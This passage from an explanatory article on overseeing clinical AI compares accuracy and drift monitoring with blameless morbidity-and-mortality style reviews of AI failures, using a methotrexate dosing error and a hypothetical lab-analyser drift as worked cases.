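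The kind of monitoring an accreditation rule requires also matters. Fang and colleagues developed the ensembled monitoring model, so they have an interest in rules that favour real-time confidence signals. They concede that the model needs labelled data for each new use, which could exclude hospitals with few staff or little computing power. More hospitals could meet a rule that only required an accuracy check against confirmed diagnoses and a named person to act on it. This check would also detect errors on which all the models in the ensemble agree.

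### Blameless reviews of single failures

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct bad outcomes to learn from them without blaming anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI failures and near misses. Under this proposal, a clinician who notices a problem records what the tool was asked, what it produced, what a safe answer would have been and what happened next. Investigators then preserve the logs and the model version, and a group that includes clinicians and informatics and safety experts reviews the case. The review must end with a correction, a person responsible for it and a deadline.

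The group classifies each case in four steps. The table shows the hypothetical analyser alongside one of the paper's illustrative cases, about a drug that can kill if a patient takes the weekly dose every day.

| Step | Methotrexate refill | New analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records, and a bottle from elsewhere that says "daily" | The laboratory changes its equipment |
| Mechanism | The AI accepts the bottle's instructions | The model reads higher counts as signs of infection |
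| Effect on care | It recommends a dangerous dose | Some patients get unnecessary antibiotics |
| Correction | An automatic check of the dosing frequency, and a pharmacist's review | The laboratory must warn the model's owner before it changes equipment |

The last correction shows why such a review is useful even after the technology owner has fixed the score. A drift monitor can detect the effect of the next new analyser, but a rule requiring the laboratory to warn the owner about the change lets her convert the counts before any patient gets a wrong score. Mui and colleagues also treat missing logs or an unknown model version as failures that need correcting in their own right, because without those records nobody can reconstruct the next case.

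The evidence for the method is still limited. Two clinicians classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who already knew the scheme. Reviewers who had not helped design the scheme might agree less often, particularly on real cases with incomplete records. Hospitals have yet to show that the reviews prevent repeat failures.

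Reviewing cases one at a time also can't show whether failures are becoming more common. A panel could closely examine one of the 99 missed sepsis cases without learning that the number had risen from 66. Mui and colleagues therefore intend the reviews to complement monitoring, with a drift alert as one possible trigger for a review.
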